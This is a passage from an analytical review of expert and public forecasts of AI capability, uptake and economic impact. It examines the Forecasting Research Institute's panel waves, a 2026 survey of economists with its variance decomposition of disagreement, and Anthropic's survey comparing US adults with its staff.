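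| Impact | Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with up to a year's experience | 7% | 7.8% by the end of 2040 |

The white-collar forecast covers only six occupations, and software developers made up 37% of their workers in May 2024, so it depends heavily on one profession. Growth of 2% instead of 6.8% would be a clear slowdown, but Murphy and colleagues did not ask how much of the slowdown AI would cause. Experts also disagreed about the direction of change, with a quarter expecting growth of more than 5% and another quarter a fall of more than 4%.

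Few of these questions pair well. AI's ability to solve difficult mathematics problems has little to do with its use in ride-hailing or companionship. Wave 4 came closer, with questions about a programming benchmark and junior hiring at technology companies. But the benchmark covers competition-style problems, while the hiring figure includes every kind of junior job and depends on interest rates and the business cycle as well as AI.

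### Work hours assisted by AI

To answer the question about work hours, the institute will use a future edition of a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which draws on a national survey of 3,216 people about their own use of generative AI. If the study gives a range, the institute will use the midpoint. If there is no new edition, the institute will choose a similar study, and if it finds none, the panel will estimate the current value.

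Experts' forecasts for the end of 2030 varied widely. The median was 18%, but a quarter of experts expected 9% or less and a quarter expected 30% or more. The public's median was 10%.

Reports give different baselines because the St. Louis study's estimates changed. Panellists saw a figure of 2%, the midpoint of the range in an early version. The background text for the same question cited a later range of 1.3–5.4%, with a midpoint of about 3.4%. A newer version gave 1.6–6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues used its midpoint, 4.1%, as the baseline in their report.

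The growth implied by the forecast depends on the baseline. An increase from 2% to 18% is ninefold, or about 42% a year, while an increase from 4.1% to 18% is a little over fourfold, or about 27% a year. The report's headline of a fourfold increase therefore combines the experts' answer with a baseline they never saw. If they chose 18% as a plausible level for 2030, seeing the corrected baseline might not have changed their answer. If they were thinking in multiples, the same ninefold increase from the corrected baseline would have given 37%.

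The same problem affects the first result. Todd compares a 4% forecast for the end of 2025 with an outcome of 5.7%, probably for this question. If so, panellists expected the share to double from 2%, but it rose by only about 40% from the revised 4.1%. Their forecast would then have been too low even though they overestimated the growth of AI use at work.

Assisted hours are a reasonable measure of how widely people use AI, but not of how much more they produce. The developers in METR's 2025 trial worked many AI-assisted hours and took longer to finish their work. Self-reports can also miss AI built into other products. Murphy and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than half of Americans said they used AI products, although each week 99% used tools containing AI, such as navigation apps.

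The share of work hours assisted by AI could fall as automation increases. Suppose an office has ten bookkeepers and five of them use AI all day, so AI assists half the hours. If AI then replaces those five, the remaining hours are all unassisted and the share drops to zero. A low figure in 2030 would be weak evidence of low uptake if AI agents were doing a lot of work without people.

### Early results on capability

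The panel's forecast for FrontierMath proved too low within months. The median expert expected a top score of 31% by the end of 2025, but the best score was about 41%. The AI Digest respondents, who had answered at least five months earlier, had a median forecast of 40%. The panel's forecast may have been lower because LEAP gave its panellists a baseline of 19%, from Epoch AI's own tests, while many AI Digest respondents had seen the higher score that OpenAI reported for o3. By September 2026 the top score was 94%. The median expert had given only a 25% chance of a score above 93% at the end of 2030, though the two figures may not cover the same set of problems.

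The programming forecast failed even faster. In Wave 4, the median expert expected a top score of 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A commenter on the results pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15 problems in the hard section, so each problem was worth almost seven points. This makes the size of the jump less precise, but the forecast for 2026 was still far too low. In earlier work by the Forecasting Research Institute, both experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

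The Millennium Prize question is an example of one that could remain unsettled even if the event it describes happened. Six of the seven problems were open when the panel answered, and the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2027.

The question resolves "yes" only if there is a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems. If people also worked on the proof, most of a panel of five mathematicians must agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that the proof would probably have been impossible without it. Clay's rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and the prize, and the only prize awarded so far came more than seven years after publication. If AI solved a problem in 2026 and Clay said nothing until it awarded the prize, the 2027 question would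 resolve "no". Many panellists with low forecasts gave this delay as a reason, so the 10% forecast partly reflects the expected delay.

There is no similar run of results for uptake. The only apparent result so far depends on a faulty baseline, and the questions about driverless trips and AI companions first resolve on figures for 2027. It is therefore too early to conclude that the panel forecasts uptake better than capability.

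### What changed by Wave 8

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the first question repeated from the panel's first wave. The institute asked it again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The question uses the writer Nate Silver's "technological Richter scale", which ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, the Industrial Revolution at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. Panellists give the probability that AI will be at each level by the end of 2040.

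Experts gave Levels 9 and 10 a combined chance of 35%, compared with 32% in the first wave. Since Level 9 includes the Industrial Revolution, this is roughly a forecast of transformative AI by 2040.

Changes among people who answered both times are better evidence, because they can't come from people joining or leaving the panel. The average level rose by 0.20 for experts (from 7.86 to 8.06), 0.39 for superforecasters (from 7.50 to 7.89) and 0.07 for the public. Most people (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

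This was a modest revision in nine months during which scores on capability benchmarks rose substantially. But it doesn't show that capability forecasts changed more than uptake forecasts, because the repeated question was about neither. To test that, the institute would have to repeat at least one question of each kind, such as those on FrontierMath and AI-assisted work hours, and compare the same people's answers. The Richter-scale question is also a loose measure of impact. The institute considers it too subjective to resolve, so it awards no accuracy prize for it.

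Wave 8 also included new capability questions. Panellists forecast the longest METR time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. From a baseline of 1.5 hours, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Both dates now look too late, because METR's latest horizon of up to 27 hours at 50% success implies about 4.5 to 7 hours at 80%, if the ratio from its original study still holds.

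The institute asked for the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system must be on sale and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much as human labour, so a qualifying system could still be too expensive for most employers. The cost condition is much looser than in the AI Impacts survey, which requires machines to be cheaper than people.

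The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, a median date of 2050. The institute's headline omits that assumption and gives 2050 as the date by which experts expect AGI. Someone with both median answers would put the chance of AGI at only 40% by 2050 (half of 80%), 50% by the late 2050s and 60% by 2065.

### Forecasting what the panel will say

The AGI question relies on *intersubjective resolution*, which means settling a question by what a panel later judges. This lets the institute reward accuracy on broad questions that cannot be settled with benchmarks or official statistics. In the first wave, the institute used it for three scenarios of AI progress by the end of 2030.

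| Scenario | Software | Research | Household robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI handles about half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions | Make coffee in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help |
| Moderate | AI handles almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Rapid but incremental advances, with human assistants | Work in any US home as fast as most people |
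| Rapid | No human freelancer can outperform AI | Years of work take days, weeks or months | Work in any home in the world, faster than most people |

The scenarios describe AI's capabilities, whether or not anyone uses them. AI must be able to perform each task about as reliably as a professional and for no more than a professional's 2025 salary. The institute will ask the panel which scenario best matches AI's progress in December 2030. In 2025, it asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030. On average, experts answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

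The first version of the report by Murphy and colleagues described these answers as probabilities, for example "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard objected that a share of votes is not a probability. If a pollster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 90%. Another writer, known as titotal, developed the argument and raised it with the institute.

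Three imaginary panellists show how little we can infer from the 23%. The institute scores answers by squared error, so the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the possible shares.

| What the panellist believes | Best answer | Chance that "rapid" is the panel's top choice |
|---|---|---|
| 23% of the panel will certainly choose "rapid" | 23% | 0% |
| There is a 10% chance that 95% will choose it, and a 90% chance that 15% will | 23% | 10% |
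| There is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it, and otherwise nobody will | 23% | 23% |

The institute accepted the criticism, and by early December 2025 it had changed the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording couldn't correct the answers of people who had misread the question, and nobody knows how many did. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, and the scenario descriptions were long enough to distract people from the exact wording.

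Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the design by arguing that a stubborn panellist might always call progress rapid, and that asking what others will conclude separates that person's view from the panel's. He also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's findings, which rest on many questions. I think this is mostly right, but the 23% was a prominent part of the case that experts expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. titotal proposed asking people for their own probability of each scenario and, separately, what they think the panel will say, which seems better than choosing between the two kinds of question.

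The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the original confusion because panellists give the probability of a definite event, a majority vote. Their answers still depend on two beliefs, one about AI and one about the panel. A person could be sure that AGI will arrive by 2040 and still give a low probability because other panellists might refuse to call it AGI.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress and that the question has no option for less. One of the report's authors, who was not speaking officially for the institute, replied that panellists only had to pick the *best* match, so "slow" also covers anything slower. Uneven progress is now the more likely difficulty. METR's time horizon passed eight hours in early 2026, which suggests that the software part of the slow scenario is close or already here, although freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks.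 Robots could still be well behind in 2030, and panellists would then have to decide how much a coffee-making robot matters compared with a superhuman programmer.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) also objects to the institute's use of "bullish" in summarizing superforecasters' views on when AI will match them at forecasting, and argues that the full report on Wave 5 is more nuanced. Good Judgment maintains the list of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its advice to check the full report is sound.

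### Health and happiness under slow and rapid progress

Later waves focus more on impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers Wave 9, on subjects such as catastrophes and losses from cybercrime. For Wave 10, in June and July 2026, panellists made separate forecasts conditional on slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. These forecasts don't depend on how likely either scenario is, so the confusion over the 23% doesn't affect them.

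The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasts for health, as well as economic growth, differ greatly depending on how fast AI progresses. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. US life expectancy, which was 79 years in 2023, is forecast to reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress.

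Many panellists doubted that new treatments would do much about the three diseases in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high. Several thought AI could help more by reducing poverty. Someone tracking only AI's ability to discover drugs would miss both points.

Panellists also estimated how much the average US chatbot user would need to be paid to give up AI for a month. The median expert put it at about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. A minority of very heavy users can raise this average.

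Faster progress made almost no difference to the forecasts of life satisfaction. People worldwide rated their lives at an average of 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most groups expected about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040 under either scenario. Panellists noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly changed the average. An impact question based on life satisfaction could therefore resolve "no change" even if AI had added years to people's lives.

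## The 2026 study of economists: growth forecasts for given levels of AI capability

Someone who thinks rapid AI progress is unlikely and someone who thinks it would change little may give the same forecast for economic growth. To tell these beliefs apart, for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked each respondent how likely three levels of AI capability were by 2030, what the US economy would look like at each level, and what it would look like all things considered.

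The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, but their median forecast was 2.5% annual growth, close to the recent average. When they assumed rapid progress, in which AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, their median forecast rose only to 3.3% for 2025–2029. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, though other work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that people disagree mainly about AI itself.

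### The respondents and the scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Of the 4,866 experts invited, about 2.5% ended up in the sample: 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry and 25 AI policy researchers. The survey also included 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The researchers combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts" in most of their results.

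The response rate was probably low because the survey took eight hours on average, far longer than a typical LEAP survey. Experts earned $100 an hour and could win prizes for their written reasoning, but not for accuracy. These payments encouraged careful thought but gave experts no financial reason to submit the forecast they believed rather than one that was easier to defend.

Of the economists, 43 specialised in growth and technology and 24 in AI. Only two came from a third group of well-known economists, which included Nobel prizewinners. The respondents were younger and less experienced than the invited group as a whole, and only 35% were from North America, although the questions were about the United States. Weighting the answers by experience and continent made little difference, but this weighting can't correct for opinions about AI that might have made some economists more likely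 to accept an eight-hour survey on the subject.

The three scenarios closely resemble those LEAP used. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses every freelance software engineer, paralegal, customer service agent and clerical worker. It can also write a Pulitzer-worthy book and negotiate its contract, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

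As in LEAP, the scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not whether anyone uses it. According to the instructions, regulation, social norms or technical difficulties might delay its use. Because progress might be uneven, respondents judged which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best overall match.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. Economists disagreed widely. A quarter gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

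### What the economists expect

The table shows the economists' median forecasts. Growth rates are annual averages for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049.

| | Recent level | 2030, all things considered | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
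| Growth in labour productivity | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Adults with a job or looking for one | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

A forecast of 2.5% growth is optimistic compared with others for the same period. Of nine other forecasts, eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and only the White House budget office's was higher, at 2.8%. Karger and colleagues calculate that the productivity forecasts imply AI will boost productivity about half as much by 2030 as information technology did in the late 1990s, and about as much by 2050.

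Growth of 3.5% under rapid progress would be high for a rich country but not unprecedented, since the US economy grew by about 4.1% a year between 1951 and 1973. The other groups' median forecasts for 2045–2049 under rapid progress were higher, at 4.0% among superforecasters, 4.5% among the public and 5.3% among AI experts. Every group's median was far below the 30% a year that some writers associate with transformative AI.

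The forecasts for work vary more with the speed of AI progress. If progress is rapid, economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall 7 percentage points, from 62% in February 2026 to 55% by 2050. If progress is slow, they expect it to fall 2.8 points, mostly because the population is ageing. Among about 270 million people aged 16 and over, the 4.2-point difference is about 11 million workers, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million jobs lost to AI.

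They warn that this estimate doesn't isolate AI's effect, because a world with rapid progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways. The calculation also treats none of the decline under slow progress as an effect of AI, although AI in that scenario can already do half of all one-day freelance programming jobs. If some of that decline is due to AI, the estimate is too low.

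Higher growth wouldn't benefit everyone equally. If the forecasts are right, the US economy in 2050 will be about 25% larger under rapid progress than in the all-things-considered forecast ($54.7 trillion compared with $43.7 trillion), but the median forecast for the typical household's income is only 7% higher ($100,000 compared with $93,175). Questions about whether AI will make ordinary families richer should therefore ask about income directly.

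The study also asks what share of work hours AI will assist, which adds a forecast of uptake, the step between capability and impact. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI is better than every clerk and paralegal and costs no more, yet the median economist expects it to assist fewer than a quarter of work hours in 2030. Economists therefore expect much of the delay to come before firms use AI at all. By 2050 the forecast share rises to 62% of work hours, but the growth forecast is still only 3.5%, so slow uptake cannot be their only reason for expecting modest growth.

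Another result raises doubts about how closely respondents connected capabilities to particular jobs. Each respondent ranked ten occupation groups by expected change in employment by 2030. Assuming rapid AI progress didn't significantly change which occupations economists expected to grow. The rankings also had no apparent relationship with a standard measure of how many of an occupation's tasks language models can speed up. This may be because so few economists ranked each occupation, or because demand and demographics matter more over five years. It could also mean that economists started from a general view of how technology affects employment and adjusted it only slightly for the AI in the scenario.

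### Why a 14% chance barely changes the total

Economists could expect a lot of AI progress and still forecast ordinary growth because they thought the most dramatic scenario was unlikely and expected it to have a fairly small effect. A 14% chance of an extra 0.8 percentage points of growth adds only about 0.11 points:

0.14 × (3.3 − 2.5) = 0.112

This is approximate, partly because the 2.5% forecast already allows for the possibility of rapid progress. Using all three scenarios avoids that problem. The median growth forecasts were 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate progress, so the weighted average is:

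(0.386 × 2.0) + (0.474 × 2.6) + (0.140 × 3.3) ≈ 2.47

The result is very close to the 2.5% that economists gave directly. Medians across respondents don't have to add up this way, but the match suggests that the forecasts are broadly consistent. The researchers had also checked each person's answers for contradictions and invited respondents to revise them.

The calculation also shows that the capability forecast matters little when the expected effects on growth are so small. With the same growth forecasts, raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, and reducing the other two chances in proportion, would increase expected growth to only about 2.8%. If rapid progress were certain, expected growth would still be only 3.3%.

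Economists who actually thought rapid progress more likely also did not forecast noticeably more growth. LEAP's members answered a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026. The median economist among them gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original study. Their median growth forecast was still 2.5% all things considered, and 3.0% under rapid progress, which was slightly lower than in the original study. The two samples also differ in other ways.

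The all-things-considered median can mislead a reader who expects explosive growth. It is the figure that respondents thought growth was equally likely to exceed or fall below, so an unlikely extreme has little effect on it. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 14% chance, is sure it would bring 30% growth, and otherwise expects about 2.3%, with the spread typical of the study. The economist's overall median would be about 2.6%, while the average across all futures would be about 6.2%. A median forecast of 2.5% therefore can't show whether economists think transformative growth is impossible or merely unlikely. The conditional forecast of 3.3% is much better evidence that most of them don't expect such growth even with very capable AI.

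Conditional forecasts also stay useful for longer. The economists estimated the probability of rapid progress before most of the capability gains of 2026, so their estimates may already be out of date. A reader who now thinks rapid progress is more likely can raise that probability and still use the growth forecasts.

### Cost, dates and bundled abilities

The study separates capability from impact more carefully than a single question about transformative AI could, but its definition of capability still depends partly on economics. AI counts as capable of a task only if it matches people on cost and reliability, so a system that could do everything in the rapid scenario for ten times a worker's wage would not qualify. The cost of AI depends on the supply of chips, the price of electricity and competition between AI companies, as well as on technical progress.

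This condition hides part of the lag between capability and impact. If researchers demonstrate an ability in 2027 but it doesn't become affordable until 2030, the study counts those three years as time before the capability arrives, while a question about the first demonstration would count them as part of the lag. The condition also makes the modest growth forecasts more striking, because firms in the rapid scenario would have no reason to reject AI for being more expensive or less reliable than their staff.

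A more serious problem is that the first economic forecasts end about a year before the deadline for the capabilities. Karger and colleagues describe the scenarios as the state of AI by the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers 2025–2029 and the first forecast of labour force participation is for the beginning of 2030. A respondent could assume that AI reaches the capabilities in the rapid scenario in December 2030 and, without contradiction, expect it to have had almost no effect on growth by the end of 2029.

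Averaging growth over five years makes the forecast harder to interpret, because the same answer could come from someone who expected a small, steady improvement or from someone who expected a sudden acceleration. The first year, 2025, was almost over by the time most respondents could have answered. If growth were 2.5% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to average about 3.8% over the next three years for the five-year average to be 3.3%. If it stayed at 2.5% until the end of 2028, it would have to reach 6.5% in 2029.

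The forecasts for 2045–2049 are better evidence because AI would have had about 15 years to affect the economy. Economists still expected growth of only 3.5% under rapid progress, so the early deadline can't be the main reason for their modest forecasts.

The comparison between scenarios in 2050 has a different problem, which is that the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Progress could be slow until then and rapid in the 2030s, so AI could have much the same abilities by 2045 in either scenario. The gap between economists' forecasts of 2.0% growth after slow progress and 3.5% after rapid progress therefore partly reflects the difference between getting very capable AI late and getting it early, and probably understates the difference between having such AI and never having it.

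Each scenario also combines mental and physical abilities. Respondents had to choose one overall match even if they thought AI would surpass every paralegal long before robots could work in any factory, so two people could forecast growth under "rapid progress" while imagining different technologies. Judging by their written explanations, respondents who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the ambiguity harmed the results only to a limited extent.

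They are less confident about showing historical data in the survey. The interface prominently displayed past growth rates, and they acknowledge that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to those rates. Showing past data is usually good forecasting practice, but it could bias answers about a scenario with no precedent. An experiment that hid the chart from half the respondents would show how much it affects their forecasts.

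### How the study divides uncertainty from disagreement

To find out what experts disagree about, the researchers needed the range of outcomes each person considered plausible. Respondents estimated the figures that growth had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below, first assuming rapid AI progress and then without that assumption. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each set of answers. They combined these distributions with the person's probability of rapid progress to calculate the growth forecast those answers implied for slow or moderate progress.

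They then divided the total variance, a measure of how widely outcomes are spread, into four parts. In the formula, *Y* is the outcome, *S* is the scenario (rapid, or slow and moderate combined) and *F* is the forecaster. E means an average, V means a variance, and a vertical bar means "given".

V(*Y*) = E[V(*Y* | *S*, *F*)] + E[V(E[*Y* | *S*, *F*] | *S*)] + E[V(E[*Y* | *S*] | *F*)] + V(E[E[*Y* | *S*] | *F*])

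The table gives the size of each part for economists, in the same order as the formula.

| Part of the variance | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
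| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. An economist who expects 3.3% growth under rapid progress typically also thinks that 1.2% or 5.5% is possible. Disagreement among economists makes up about a sixth of the variance for growth in 2025–2029, and nearly all of it is about the effects of AI at a given level of capability. Disagreement about these effects contributes about 50 times as much variance as disagreement about capability. The other groups show the same pattern.

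The 0.3% does not mean that economists nearly agree about AI's capabilities. It measures how much their disagreement about capabilities changes the *growth* forecast, which depends on how much difference they think the capabilities would make. The last part of the formula simplifies to:

(*m*₁ − *m*₀)² × V(*p*)

Here *m*₁ is average expected growth under rapid progress, *m*₀ is average expected growth otherwise, and *p* is each forecaster's probability of rapid progress. If everyone thought rapid progress would have no effect on growth, *m*₁ and *m*₀ would be equal, and this part would be zero even if half the forecasters were certain of rapid progress and the other half thought it impossible.

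For 2025–2029, the gap between *m*₁ and *m*₀ is about one percentage point. The published shares imply that economists' probabilities of rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, which changes growth forecasts by only about 0.08 points. Disagreement about growth within a scenario is larger, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If economists expected rapid progress to add ten points of growth instead of one, the same differences in probability would change their forecasts by about 0.8 points, and disagreement about capability would affect forecasts more than disagreement about growth within a scenario.

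The method can show that capability beliefs matter more, as it does in an invented example in the study. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth with it and 2.4% without it. Disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 3%. The method didn't show this for the real economists because they expected rapid progress to have a small average effect on growth.

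Other choices in the analysis may also reduce the measured importance of capability beliefs:

- The researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios because they had full ranges only for rapid progress and for all things considered. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the resulting difference in their growth forecasts counts as disagreement about effects.
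- They excluded answers that implied an impossible distribution, up to about a fifth of the economists' answers on some questions. This can happen when someone combines a high chance of rapid progress with a narrow overall range, so the exclusions may have removed some of the people most confident in AI.
- They capped growth at 10% to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the variance. Forecasts above 10% are the ones most likely to make capability beliefs important.

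Combining the slow and moderate scenarios probably doesn't reverse the result for economists. Their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, so even two people who give slow progress a 17% and a 60% chance should differ by only about 0.3 points for that reason. The effects of the exclusions and the cap are harder to judge. The cap probably matters more for AI experts, some of whom forecast growth well above it.

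The finding therefore holds reasonably well for the economists in the study. If they all adopted the same probability of rapid progress, their growth forecasts would still differ almost as much. Capability beliefs may matter more in a wider debate that includes people who expect AI to produce explosive growth.

### Cunningham's compendium

Cunningham (2025) collects published forecasts from that wider debate in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. For each forecast, he lists the extra annual growth expected from AI and, where possible, the implications for employment, workers' share of income and consumer benefits. Two early forecasts, both from 2023, are 1.5 percentage points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 points from the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek.

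Karger and colleagues quote his explanation for the range: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks the range is due mainly to differences in how quickly forecasters expect AI's capabilities to improve, and less to their views on AI's current economic impact, how fast it will spread and how easily it can replace human services.

Some of the best-known forecasts support him. Karger and colleagues describe Acemoglu's very low estimate as one for realistic near-term adoption of AI with limited abilities. Philip Trammell and Korinek review models in which AI automates both production and research, and growth keeps accelerating. The two sides partly agree on the economic theory but apply it to very different AI, so the gap between an estimate like Acemoglu's and a forecast that assumes full automation mostly reflects different assumptions about AI.

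But published forecasts usually give a single path for the economy and don't show what the forecaster would expect if AI progressed as someone else predicts. A technologist who predicts 20% growth may expect better AI than an economist does, expect firms to adopt it faster, or both. The compendium shows that forecasts differ, but telling these explanations apart would require more information about each forecaster.

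In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) say they think the explosion in AI capabilities that technologists predicted has already begun and will continue. Yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They contrast this with a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year. Since they already expect AI to be highly capable, this disagreement is about economics.

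The two accounts also cover different people. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), Cunningham divides forecasters into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists" and mainly wants to explain the gap between them. The variance analysis mostly measures differences between individuals within a group. Economists could disagree with each other mainly about economics and with AI developers mainly about AI.

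Karger and colleagues found only small differences between their groups, but their sample included only 27 respondents from the AI industry and may not include many people with the most extreme views. When economists and AI experts assumed the same rapid AI progress, their median growth forecasts differed by only 0.4 percentage points for 2025–2029 but by 1.8 points for 2045–2049. The two groups therefore still disagreed about AI's long-term effects when they assumed the same capabilities in 2030.

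Asterisk suggests that the two sides' different starting beliefs about the world are a third source of disagreement, and notes that they remain far apart even with an incentive to find common ground. This fits the economists' written explanations, which relied more on general views about how economies absorb technology than on the details of each scenario. The variance analysis would count this as disagreement about economics, but better evidence about AI's abilities might do little to resolve it.

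### Anthropic's survey of the public and its staff

In August 2026 Anthropic asked the US public and its own employees mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reports the results from 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff. The results seem to support Cunningham's explanation, because the two groups expect very different capabilities but have similar views on how AI's effect on their own work relates to unemployment.

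| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could handle by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could take on four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Say AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 26% | 59% |
| Growth in US GDP in 2030 that the median person's answers imply | 5.4% | 17.1% |

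The figures on US adults' own work cover only people with jobs, and the time-savings figure covers only people who use AI at work. The overall shares of working time and the growth figures come from PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the survey.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was very similar in strength. PyTorchKR reports that the researchers therefore doubt that the groups hold different theories of the labour market, and think they have had different experiences of what AI can do. This evidence is useful but covers only one economic relationship. Two people could agree that automation raises unemployment and still disagree about how much it raises output.

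The growth figures can't settle the question, because respondents did not forecast growth. The researchers calculated GDP by putting each person's answers about capabilities, adoption, AI's autonomy, time savings and finding new work into the same model equations. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, in which AI automates a growing share of mental work, raising productivity and forcing some workers to look for jobs in other occupations.

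The model would produce the same growth for an Anthropic engineer and a retired teacher who gave the same answers to the questions it uses. They could disagree about whether slow physical processes would hold back the rest of the economy, for example, only through their answers on adoption. Karger and colleagues instead fixed the level of capability and asked respondents to judge its effect on the economy. The two designs therefore allow different kinds of disagreement, which may explain much of the conflict between their conclusions.

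Results for the US public show how much the method matters. In the study by Karger and colleagues, members of the public forecast growth directly, and their median was 2.4% a year for 2025–2029, or 3.5% assuming rapid progress. The answers of the median US adult in Anthropic's survey imply 5.4% growth in 2030. The later survey date, the samples or the use of a single year instead of a five-year average could explain some of the difference. But the model can produce 5.4% from the answers of people who don't expect growth that high. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that the typical respondent's answers imply a GDP 10% higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, a figure few people would be likely to give if asked about GDP directly.

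Beliefs about time savings account for the largest part of the gap between 5.4% and 17.1%, according to PyTorchKR. These beliefs are hard to classify as being about either capability or economics, because the time AI saves depends on the model, but also on the task, the user's skill and how long it takes to check the result. Anthropic's staff may save far more time than most workers because AI is especially good at programming. Both groups could be right about their own jobs, but the staff's answers would still be a poor basis for estimating growth across the economy.

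The answers are also self-reported, and METR's 2025 trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. Tools have improved a great deal since then, but a model that relies on people's estimates of time savings will produce a higher growth estimate if people exaggerate those savings.

The samples differ in ways that could widen the gap in capability beliefs. Anthropic's employees chose to work at a company that expects very powerful AI, and many have a financial interest in its success. They also use the company's models every day, which may give them better information than the public has. The public sample came from an opt-in online panel and was weighted to match the US population. PyTorchKR reports that a second survey of 7,613 adults in September gave an implied growth rate of 5.6%, so the public result is at least stable. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to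 44% in about a month.

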